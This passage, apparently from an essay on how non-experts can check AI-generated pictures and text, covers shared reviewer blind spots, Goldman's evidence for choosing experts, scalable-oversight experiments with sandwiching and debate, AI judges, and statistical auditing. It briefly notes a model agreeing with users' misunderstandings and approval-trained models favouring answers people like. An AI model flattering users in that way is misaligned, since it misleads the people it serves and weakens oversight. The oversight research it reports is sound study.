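A clearer example from the *EduPanel* experiment is a biology video about meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator said that the cell copies its DNA in prophase I, the first stage of the division, but it does so earlier, during interphase. The AI system pointed out the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated the video on their own. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

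The researchers recruited these people for their teaching experience and had them all rate videos in four subjects, so most were probably lay reviewers for at least some of the videos. They could judge whether the narrator explained meiosis clearly, but a clear explanation can still have a step in the wrong place.

An error that nearly all lay reviewers miss for the same reason is a *shared blind spot*. Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help. Twelve teachers missed the error about DNA, and a thirteenth who didn't know when cells copy their DNA would have missed it too. A biologist would have had a much better chance of catching it.

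People who build AI systems can also lack the right expertise. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, three members of the research team labeled the errors in 68 answers before the ten scientists took part. Two were scientists who had written the papers in question, and the third was a specialist in language models. Together they used 49 different labels. The scientists and the specialist had 20 in common, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the specialist.

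One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The language-model specialist noted that important information was missing. The scientist identified it as the main early test, which had taught the engineers most of what they needed to improve the array.

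## Helping a non-expert to check

Most people who look at a generated picture or document have no expert on its subject to ask. They can search the web, question the model, consult a second model or use a technical check such as a watermark detector. These aids give people who can't judge the content itself something they can judge, such as a quotation or a score. They fail when the quotation or score looks fine but the content is wrong.

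Philosophers have studied an older version of this problem. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) asked how people can reasonably believe things for which they have no evidence themselves. Hardwig believed in the physics of relativity, for example, though he had struggled with first-year calculus and couldn't read the books that support it. He answered that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim.

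Someone who doesn't know what counts as a good reason in a field has trouble telling whether a supposed expert has any. Hardwig thought asking the right questions would expose some quacks, "but only the more obvious ones". A patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but is then relying on even more experts.

Hardwig also argued that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence, which is a problem for AI output. A client can assume that a lawyer advising on a fence has read the planning rules. But a generated image of a wave comes from a model that learned to remove noise from photographs, and perhaps nobody involved ever asked whether that wave could break. If a text model cites a real source and reports it correctly, the chain can end with the source's author.

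### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001) was more hopeful in *Experts*. He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' expertise, their interests, and their track records. He also distinguished *exoteric* statements, which a novice can assess, from *esoteric* ones.

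A novice can't assess most of an expert's argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thought this was a reasonable, though fallible, sign of greater expertise. He warned against relying on quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too. Language models nearly always reply quickly and smoothly, and a person using one chatbot has no opposing expert to compare it with.

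Appraisals include degrees and professional licences, which show that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a benchmark score, but a good score on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to performance on another, as Nano Banana Pro's results on GenExam and *GenOlympiad* showed.

To show how interests can matter, Goldman cited research on studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A language model's developer has an interest in publishing flattering results about the model, and training on human approval favours answers that people like. A reader who knows this has reason to be careful in general, but can't tell from it which sentence is wrong.

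Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Only someone with specialist knowledge can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a car owner can check a mechanic's diagnosis by seeing whether the car starts.

Later events sometimes reveal an error in AI output, for example when a program crashes. Usually, though, nothing happens later to reveal that a surfing picture put the wave's lip in the wrong place. Track records are also specific to a subject and a model version, so good chemistry diagrams from one version don't show that the next will draw bicycles correctly.

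### When agreement counts as evidence

A novice might ask several experts and go with the majority. Goldman showed that this can be a mistake even if each expert is fairly reliable. When expert X endorses a claim, the novice should multiply the odds that it is true by

P(X endorses it | true) / P(X endorses it | false).

If expert Y then agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by

P(Y endorses it | X does, true) / P(Y endorses it | X does, false).

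Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%. If Y is just as reliable and judges independently, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again, to give 94%. But if Y always repeats X, Y will agree with X whether the claim is true or false, so the probability stays at 80%. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only some of the time, but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

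In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, a follower's opinion could carry some weight if the follower had good reasons for choosing that leader. But this gives little support to asking the same chatbot a question five times and counting the answers.

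*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an example of experts agreeing without being accurate. Fifteen experts in improving web pages predicted the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and measures which works better. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases.

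Yet the experts agreed with each other fairly strongly, at 0.53, where chance agreement would be 0. The correlation among their verdicts was 0.54. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of *n* people is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation),

which gives about 1.8 for the 15 experts. A panel of AI models had the same problem, with 16 votes worth about two independent ones. Experts and models seem to have shared the same mistaken ideas about what makes a web page successful.

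These people were experts by reputation, but on this task they would not meet Goldman's stricter definition, which requires an expert to hold a substantial body of true beliefs. A web page's appearance may also reveal very little about how visitors will behave, whereas a surfing picture shows the leash plainly enough for a surfer to check it. The result shows that members of a unanimous panel can share a blind spot, but for these reasons it doesn't suggest that 15 surfers would do no better than chance.

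*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to decide whom to believe, which are to try to assess the issue directly or to assess the reliability of the people making the claims. Goldman chose the second because experts have such an advantage in assessing the issue itself. Aids for checking AI output use both approaches. Search and debate help a person assess the claim, while an AI judge is another source whose reliability the person has to assess.

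### Looking it up

GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows how little web search can help with very difficult questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% not counting mistakes they later recognised.

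Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the non-experts found the answer to about 12% of the questions and the experts to about 53%. The gap in knowledge was therefore larger than the gap in raw scores.

GPQA is close to the worst case for search because its questions were chosen to be ones that search wouldn't solve. Deloitte's two invented books are close to the best case. GPQA participants also had to choose an answer, whereas a person checking AI output already has one and can search for evidence against it.

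AI models have since overtaken both groups. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, when the test came out. OpenAI now reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores aren't exactly comparable with the human ones, which cover all 448 questions, while Diamond includes only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

A non-expert with a well-defined science question would therefore probably do better to ask a strong model than to spend half an hour searching. But the model isn't an independent check if it also wrote the answer, and it might not notice a misplaced lip in a picture of a wave.

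Search also helps only the people who use it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. Comparing the output with other sources was mentioned by 25%.

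These are people's own accounts of what they do. The survey didn't observe them checking or measure how many errors they found, so it can't show whether 75% of people check effectively. Some may have said they checked because it sounds responsible. Because the question was open, some people who compare sources may not have mentioned it.

Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check only when something seems suspicious may not check an answer if all its errors are hard to spot, as domain errors are for a lay reviewer.

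One respondent checked AI output at first but became more trusting after using AI for a long time. This is Goldman's method of judging by track record, which works only if the user can recognise failures. Someone who accepts 50 answers, five of which contain domain errors they can't see, will remember all 50 as correct.

Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes. They preferred instructions to double-check, and some wanted to know how. For a surfing picture, "check which ankle the leash is on" would be more useful advice than "check this picture", but someone who knows surfing has to write it.

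### Questioning the model

A non-expert can also question the model itself. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a design called *sandwiching*. The researchers choose a task on which a model has more knowledge than the participants but does worse than experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the model without the experts' help, and the researchers then compare the results with what experts can do.

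In one task, participants answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. They got 57% right without any help and 75% right when they could chat with the model. The model alone got between 57% and 66%, depending on how the researchers prompted it. Participants using the model therefore did better than either did alone, but worse than a committee of experts, which an earlier estimate put at 90%.

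The participants learned to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that the model's answer wouldn't influence them too early. They also asked about each option in a new conversation and looked for contradictions. A person could check legal advice the same way, by asking in separate conversations whether a fence needs permission, what Section 106 covers and what height limits apply.

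Participants improved, but they were too confident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When their combined votes gave the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time. They sometimes accepted false claims because the model made the claims sound plausible and they didn't know enough to object. The model also tended to accept participants' corrections, so it sometimes agreed with their misunderstandings.

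The results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth who did unusually well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which methods worked, but someone checking a real document doesn't get that feedback. The model is now very old. A better one would make fewer mistakes, but those that remained might be harder to notice.

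### Making two models argue

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model looks for faults in the other's argument, whereas an ordinary conversation with a chatbot has no opponent to do this. The person can also use Goldman's test of whether one side answers the other's objections.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this with questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the human judges couldn't. The judges saw two possible answers and up to three rounds of argument. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story, and the judges knew to trust only verified quotations.

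Khan and colleagues compared their method with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The table includes both methods and Bowman's experiment, in which the single model was meant to be helpful.

| Experiment | No help | One model | Two models debating | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 57% | 75% | not tested | 25% |
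| Questions about unseen stories (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Claims about COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 61–63% | 60% | 70% | 50% |

The 88% in the story experiment is close to the 89% that people scored in earlier work when they could read the text. However, the judges lacked only the story, which any of them could have understood, whereas a non-surfer judging a wave can see the whole image but lacks the ability to interpret it. The researchers also trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who did best on measures such as the quality of their explanations, so ordinary readers might do worse.

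The COVID-19 figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The study's 68 participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. The models had references to cite, and experts determined the correct answers by checking the claims against journal articles.

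Participants gave an answer, heard from one model or a debate between two, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The overall change with a single adviser was small because many participants switched in each direction. Those who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. Those who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

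The participants were somewhat better at accepting good advice than at resisting bad advice, but a wrong adviser still misled about half of those who had been right. The experiment required the adviser to be wrong far more often than a current model normally would be. Even so, the result suggests that it is risky to ask one model to explain its own answer and accept whatever explanation sounds convincing.

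After debate, participants were still wrong about three claims in ten and too confident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Participants with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Comparing debate with a single adviser may make debate look better than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that a single adviser can lead judges to rely too heavily on a machine. It also describes an experiment in which the strongest alternative to debate was "double consultancy", where the judge hears a separate case for each answer. Part of debate's benefit may therefore come from hearing both sides, whether or not they reply to each other. Someone could get much of this benefit with little effort by asking a model for the best case against its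 answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) compared a single adviser with two forms of debate and with group discussion. Some participants discussed the question with other people, and others with two AI models that each defended one answer in messages of up to 50 words. Debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help weaker AI models correct theirs. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 20 people for each combination of conditions, which is enough to detect a moderate effect but might be too few to detect a small one.

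Results for AI judges differ between experiments. The AI judges that Rahman and colleagues tested got 69.8% right after a debate, about the same as people, and 78.5% when given human-like backgrounds and beliefs. Differences in model and task may explain why the later study found something different. Anyone who wanted to replace the human judge in a debate with an AI would have to test that particular AI first.

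### When a quotation can settle the argument

Debate is likely to help most when a disagreement comes down to something the judge can check. In Goldman's terms, a verified quotation makes an esoteric claim partly exoteric. A judge who knows nothing about social security law can still read a passage in which Terry Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare, and see that Deloitte's report cited him for something else.

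Debate can also expose omissions, such as the height limit that the advice about the coloured fence left out. Because a second model's task is to argue against the first, it may mention the limit and quote the rule. The homeowner could then measure the fence. This assumes that the second model can supply the correct rule and that nothing more obscure overrides it, such as a condition on an old planning permission.

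Debate would work equally well for some errors in surfing pictures. One model could point out that the leash is attached to the surfer's front leg and cite the rule from a surfing manual that it belongs on the rear leg. A non-surfer could then check the picture against the rule and decide.

A dispute about the lip would be harder to settle. One model might argue that the lip is pitching from the steep part of the wave, and the other that the water there is too flat to break. Both could cite the same correct rule. The judge would still have to look at the water and decide how steep it was, which a non-surfer finds difficult. The judge could then be left choosing between two confident descriptions of the same picture. None of these experiments used pictures, so this limit is an inference from what made the text debates work.

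### Checking a translation you can't read

Someone who sends a machine-translated letter in a language they can't read is an extreme case of a lay reviewer, because they know exactly what the letter should mean but can't tell whether the translation is accurate. One common aid is *back-translation*, in which a program translates the letter back into the sender's language so they can compare it with the original.

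Back-translation can expose a missing "not" or a wrong date, but it can miss an error that the second translation corrects. Suppose a program translates "take one tablet once a day" into Spanish but leaves "once" untranslated. In Spanish, *once* means eleven. A second program may correct the mistake when it translates the sentence back into English, so the sender would not notice that the patient's copy says "eleven".

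Other errors disappear in the translation back because the sender's language lacks a distinction that the other language makes. Spanish has a familiar and a formal word for "you", and both come back into English as "you", so a letter that uses the familiar word for a judge would pass the check. The sender may also reject a good translation because the translation back into English is clumsy.

A *quality estimate* is a model's prediction of how good a translation is, made without a correct version for comparison. It may appear as a score for each sentence or as highlighting on doubtful words. It can point the sender to a sentence that they should rephrase or show to a speaker of the language. But a sentence with one wrong number may still score well if every other word is right. The sender also has to decide what score is low enough to worry about, which sets the criterion without improving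 sensitivity.

A person can check a picture similarly by asking a model to describe the picture in detail without giving the model the original request. If the description mentions a leash on the front ankle, a non-surfer can look up whether the leash belongs there. But a captioning model that confuses left and right could describe the picture the user asked for instead of the one they got, just as the second translator corrected the dosage.

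### Asking an AI judge

An AI judge is quicker and cheaper than a specialist, and it can check every picture or sentence. One way to test it is to measure how often it agrees with specialists. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science. Each person compared two AI-written research reports without knowing which method had produced each one, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

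An AI judge agreed with 68% of the experts' individual verdicts and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. It agreed with a typical expert more often than two experts agreed with each other. But with only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and guessing between two choices would give about 50%.

Agreement on which report is better also doesn't show whether either report is correct. In the A/B-test experiment, experts and models agreed on answers that were no better than chance. Planted errors are a better test than agreement.

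Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had a language model rewrite correct answers with increasingly serious errors. In one example, the mildest version dated the adoption of the American Declaration of Independence to 5 August 1776, and the worst had the colonies leaving Spanish rule. A method that split each answer into separate claims and compared them with a correct answer tracked the growing number of errors better than a model that only gave a verdict.

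Gharsallah and colleagues also review earlier tests. In one, which covered 22 kinds of planted fault, AI judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. They did better when given a correct answer for reference, but lay reviewers often need a judge because they don't have that answer. These experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges probably catch more.

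The same applies to pictures. When GPT-5 graded the GenExam drawings, it had a correct version of each one. A magazine that wants a picture of a surfer at an imaginary beach has no correct version to give the judge. The magazine could supply rules about stance, leash and fins, but the judge would still have to work out from the picture whether the water is steep enough to break.

The judge may also have the same gap in its knowledge as the generator. Both may have learned from photographs whose captions don't mention the leash, or from the same mistaken web page. Goldman's ratio shows how this affects the value of the judge's approval. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures contain a domain error and the judge accepts 95% of the other 80.

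| | Faulty pictures accepted | Sound pictures accepted | Share of accepted pictures with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge misses 40% of the errors | 8 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 9.5% |
| Judge shares the gap and misses 95% | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 20% |

These numbers are invented. In the second row, the judge is equally likely to accept a faulty picture and a correct one, so its approval is no evidence that a picture is correct. The user can't tell which row applies, because the judge approves most pictures in both cases and may sound equally confident.

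Using a judge model from another company may reduce the problem but won't reliably remove it, because companies train on much of the same material. Giving the judge outside references should help more because they can supply what neither model learned. A judge can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, though someone still has to handle the cases it declines. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, an AI judge that gave a verdict on only half of the A/B tests reached an agreement of 0.31 with the real outcomes, or roughly 65% accuracy if the two outcomes are equally common. The human experts did no better than chance even on the predictions they were most confident about.

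### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger check. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI released in October 2026. Many of them include proofs in Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics. A small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already accepted, so elegant or confident writing has no effect on the outcome.

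A person who doesn't understand a proof can therefore run the program to check that the proof is valid. The program checks only the formal part of a manuscript. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI said that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

The person also has to trust that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. For example, mathematicians have tried for centuries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If someone's formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the proof would be one line long: any even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1), and both of those are odd. The program would correctly accept this proof, but the proof wouldn't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

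A misstated theorem is a domain error that the program can't catch, because finding it takes knowledge of the subject. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so a specialist can spend an hour checking that the statement is right and leave hundreds of pages of reasoning to the computer.

Surfing pictures have no equivalent because nobody has written a complete set of rules for which pictures show possible surfing. Physicists can simulate a breaking wave, but a program would first need to work out the shape of the water, the seabed and the rider's speed from a flat image. Many different scenes could produce the same image, and choosing the wrong one would make the rest of the check useless. Even simple rules have exceptions, such as the cutback. A program that could recognise the fins could check that they are under the board, but that would confirm only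 one detail.

### Watermarks and records of origin

Watermarks and provenance records help people judge authenticity rather than find domain errors. A *watermark* is a pattern that a generator hides in a picture so that a detector can later recognise it. A *provenance record* is information attached to a file about its origin and edits, usually with a digital signature that reveals tampering. A signed record from the camera could have spared Randy Dible the argument over his photographs of surf in front of San Diego.

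Neither can confirm that the content is correct. A missing watermark also doesn't prove that a picture is genuine, because some generators don't add watermarks and editing can damage them.

Records of origin can sometimes help a viewer check accuracy indirectly. A record that a photograph came straight from a camera rules out an impossible wave, as would the raw files that DigiDirect planned to request. If the record also includes the place and time, the viewer can compare those with the caption. A trustworthy location on the video of the tidal bore would have placed it on the Kampar River, but a viewer would still have needed to find out that the river has a bore and that the wave wasn't a tsunami.

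## Dividing the work between lay and expert reviewers

A publisher checking generated pictures can usually afford many hours from lay reviewers but only a few from experts. Adding lay reviewers helps when they notice different errors, but not when they all miss the same ones. The publisher therefore needs to use some of the experts' time to find out which errors the lay reviewers miss.

### What five lay reviewers catch

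Suppose a lay reviewer catches 30% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of error-free images. If five such reviewers check the same images, and their detections are independent, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so at least one of them flags it 83% of the time.

The same pooling also increases false alarms. If each reviewer accepts a sound picture 80% of the time, all five accept it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so at least one flags it 67% of the time. Requiring a majority to flag a picture reduces false alarms but also lets most errors through.

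| The publisher rejects a picture if | Errors caught | Sound pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer flags it | 30% | 20% |
| At least one of five flags it | 83% | 67% |
| At least three of five flag it | 16% | 6% |

Five reviewers are slightly better than one at separating faulty from sound pictures, with a d′ of 0.5 or 0.6 instead of 0.3. But the choice of rule affects what the publisher prints much more. In a batch of 100 pictures, 10 of them faulty, reviewers using the first flag rule catch eight faulty pictures and reject 60 of the 90 sound ones. Under the majority rule, they catch one or two and reject five sound ones.

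Adding more of these reviewers to a majority vote makes it worse at catching faulty pictures, because they miss 70% of them. With 25 reviewers, a majority would catch only about 2% of the errors. The usual argument for larger groups is Condorcet's jury theorem, which doesn't apply here. As *OpinionRank* (2021) states it, a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time.

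### When everyone misses the same errors

The 83% figure depends on reviewers noticing errors independently. Suppose everyone can see the same three errors in every ten, perhaps those on the simplest objects, and nobody can see the other seven. Each reviewer still catches 30%, but five reviewers together also catch only 30%, and so would 500. The 12 teachers who didn't know when a cell copies its DNA shared this kind of blind spot.

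Most cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose every reviewer misses the same half of the errors and has a 60% chance of noticing each of the others. Each reviewer still catches 30% of all errors on average. Five of them together catch 49%, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 50%.

Testing two reviewers on the same pictures with known errors can show which of the three cases applies. Both will catch a given error 9% of the time if they are independent, 18% in the mixed case and 30% if they see exactly the same things. Each reviewer's own hit rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

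Some methods try to improve on a simple vote by working out which reviewers are reliable. *OpinionRank* describes an early one by Dawid and Skene, which estimates each person's pattern of mistakes from everybody's answers. Such a method can fail when nearly all the reviewers miss the same error. If 19 non-surfers accept a surfboard leash on the front ankle and one surfer objects, the method may rate the surfer as unreliable.

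### Finding the few who know

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to recover knowledge that only a minority of a group has. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't correct the majority's error, because both sides are about equally sure.

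People who say yes, Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. Prelec and colleagues explain why comparing votes with predictions works by imagining two worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people might say yes, and since it isn't, 60% do. People don't know which world they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. Fewer people say yes than predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

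Suppose 100 people look at a picture of a surfer with the leash on the wrong ankle. Ten of them surf, and they say that something is wrong. They know that most people won't notice, so they predict that 10% will object. The other 90 see nothing wrong and predict that 2% will object. The actual share, 10%, is well above the average prediction of 2.8%, so the method selects the surfers' answer.

Prelec and colleagues made 21.3% fewer errors with this method than with a majority vote across 490 questions. The questions included 80 pictures of skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, but no AI-generated pictures. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and only 14% on general knowledge. In the general knowledge study, people mostly predicted that others' answers would split nearly evenly, which left less room for the method to overturn a majority.

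A majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter, as happened when art professionals judged prices. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

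The method can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) notes that the method's guarantee holds as the number of people grows without limit, even when experts are a minority. If 2% of people surf, a random panel of five has only a 10% chance of including a surfer, and a panel of 100 has an 87% chance. Finding one surfer and asking them would usually be cheaper than recruiting a panel that large.

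A misconception shared by a minority could also make this method give the wrong answer. Ten people who wrongly believe that every giant wave needs a jet ski, and who know that most viewers have never heard of this rule, would give the same votes and predictions as ten people who were right. Someone also has to choose the question. Asking about the leash tells people where to look, while asking "is anything wrong here?" mixes objections to different things.

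### Auditing a random sample

An expert who can't check every picture can check a random sample. If the sample contains no errors, the share of faulty pictures in the whole collection is probably small, but it may not be zero. When a share *p* of the pictures is faulty, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so 3% is the upper limit with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures checked.

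This limit assumes that the expert catches every error. If the expert catches only 80%, the limit rises to 3.7%. A clean audit may mean very little if the reviewer's expertise is in a different field, as when a cyclist checks surfing pictures.

The limit also applies only to the collection as a whole. If just five of the 100 pictures showed surfing, finding no errors in them would be compatible with an error rate of up to 45% among surfing pictures. A publisher who wants to know the error rate for surfing pictures has to sample them separately.

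### Correcting the lay reviewers' count

Experts can also check a small sample to correct an error rate that lay reviewers have estimated from a much larger one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions. Lay ratings can take the place of those predictions. For an average, the method matches what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

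Suppose lay reviewers flag 8% of 10,000 pictures. Experts and lay reviewers then both check another 200, chosen at random from the same source, and the experts flag 21% while the lay reviewers flag 7%. The lay figure is 14 percentage points too low on the shared pictures, so the corrected estimate for the collection is

8% + (21% − 7%) = 22%.

The correction works even if lay reviewers are badly biased, as long as the experts are right and the pictures both groups reviewed are a fair sample. It estimates how many pictures have errors but doesn't identify which ones. If the experts confirmed errors in 12 of the 14 pictures that lay reviewers flagged in the sample, about 690 of the 800 flagged pictures in the large set have errors. About 1,500 more pictures with errors are among those the lay reviewers accepted.

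The lay ratings add little precision in this example. With the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 5.2 percentage points either way. The experts' 200 checks alone would give an estimate of 21% with a margin of 5.6 points. If the experts had agreed with only three of the 14 flags, roughly what chance would produce, the corrected estimate's margin would be 6.7 points, and the publisher would have done better to ignore the lay ratings.

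*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes a version that gives the cheap ratings an adjustable weight. The estimate is right on average at any fixed weight, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as one from the experts alone. When lay reviewers can't see the errors, the best weight is close to zero.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two experts who check the same pictures separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with six in common. The second expert caught six of the first expert's 12, or half. If that expert catches half of all errors, the 10 they found must be half of the total, so there are about 20. The general formula is

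first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors in common.

Together the two experts found 16 different errors, which leaves about four that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers miss the same kinds of errors. If the pictures contained another 20 errors that neither expert could see, they would still find 12 and 10 errors, with six in common, and the formula would still give 20 when the true number was 40. Two non-surfers who found exactly the same errors could wrongly conclude that they had found them all.

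The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer studies the waves and the other studies the boards, they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough. With two errors in common, the same counts of 12 and 10 would give an estimate of 60. The formula works best when the two reviewers look for the same things, don't talk to each other, and find enough errors that one more or fewer in common wouldn't change the estimate much.

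### Planting errors to find a blind spot

Planted errors avoid this problem because the person who inserts them knows how many there are. The *BMJ* used them to find out how many errors its peer reviewers caught overall. A publisher can learn more by keeping a separate count for each kind of error and each group of reviewers. Here is an invented result for 30 altered photographs of surfing.

| Planted error | Lay reviewers | Lay reviewers with a checklist | Surfers |
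|---|---|---|---|
| Fins on the deck | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Leash on the front ankle | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Lip curling over a flat shoulder | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With the checklist, the lay reviewers catch 21 of the 30 errors, or 70%, but they still miss most of the misplaced wave lips. The publisher can leave fins and leashes to the lay reviewers but should have a surfer check the waves.

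Moving a surfer's leash to plant an error may leave a smudge, and reviewers might notice the smudge rather than the misplaced leash. Making similar but harmless edits to some correct pictures would show whether this is happening. The correct pictures should also include cutbacks and tow-in rides, to catch reviewers who apply a rule too strictly. Planted errors can only test for mistakes that someone thought of, so a surfing expert should choose them.

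### Criteria that specialists write

With a checklist written by a specialist, other reviewers can check many more pictures than the specialist could alone. Similarly, for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, doctors wrote criteria for a good answer, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, checks whether each answer meets them.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 doctors themselves applied 34 of HealthBench's criteria to answers. Usually two doctors marked each case as "met" or "not met", and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The doctors marked 77% of cases as met, so two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Written criteria therefore didn't produce close agreement, even among doctors. In HealthBench's own analysis, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed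 with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

Differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, so few doctors were consistently strict or lenient. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones. The method partly produces this pattern, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same marks to measure both agreement and the quality of an answer.

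Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information still explained only about 3% of the total variation, but the result suggests that publishers should give reviewers the original request with each picture. A surfer can judge a turn more easily if they know the picture is meant to show a cutback.

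Sci-VBench suggests that lay people can apply specialists' criteria, because non-experts' ratings of scientific videos moved closer to experts' ratings when the non-experts used the experts' guides. HealthBench doesn't test this, because only doctors and a model applied its criteria.

### Species identification on iNaturalist

On the website iNaturalist, people upload photographs of plants, animals and fungi, and other users identify them. This is the largest real-world example of amateurs and experts sharing the work of judging accuracy. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that a typical record becomes "Research Grade" when it has the necessary details and at least two identifications, more than two-thirds of which agree on the species. Anyone can identify a record, and an expert's vote counts no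 more than a beginner's.

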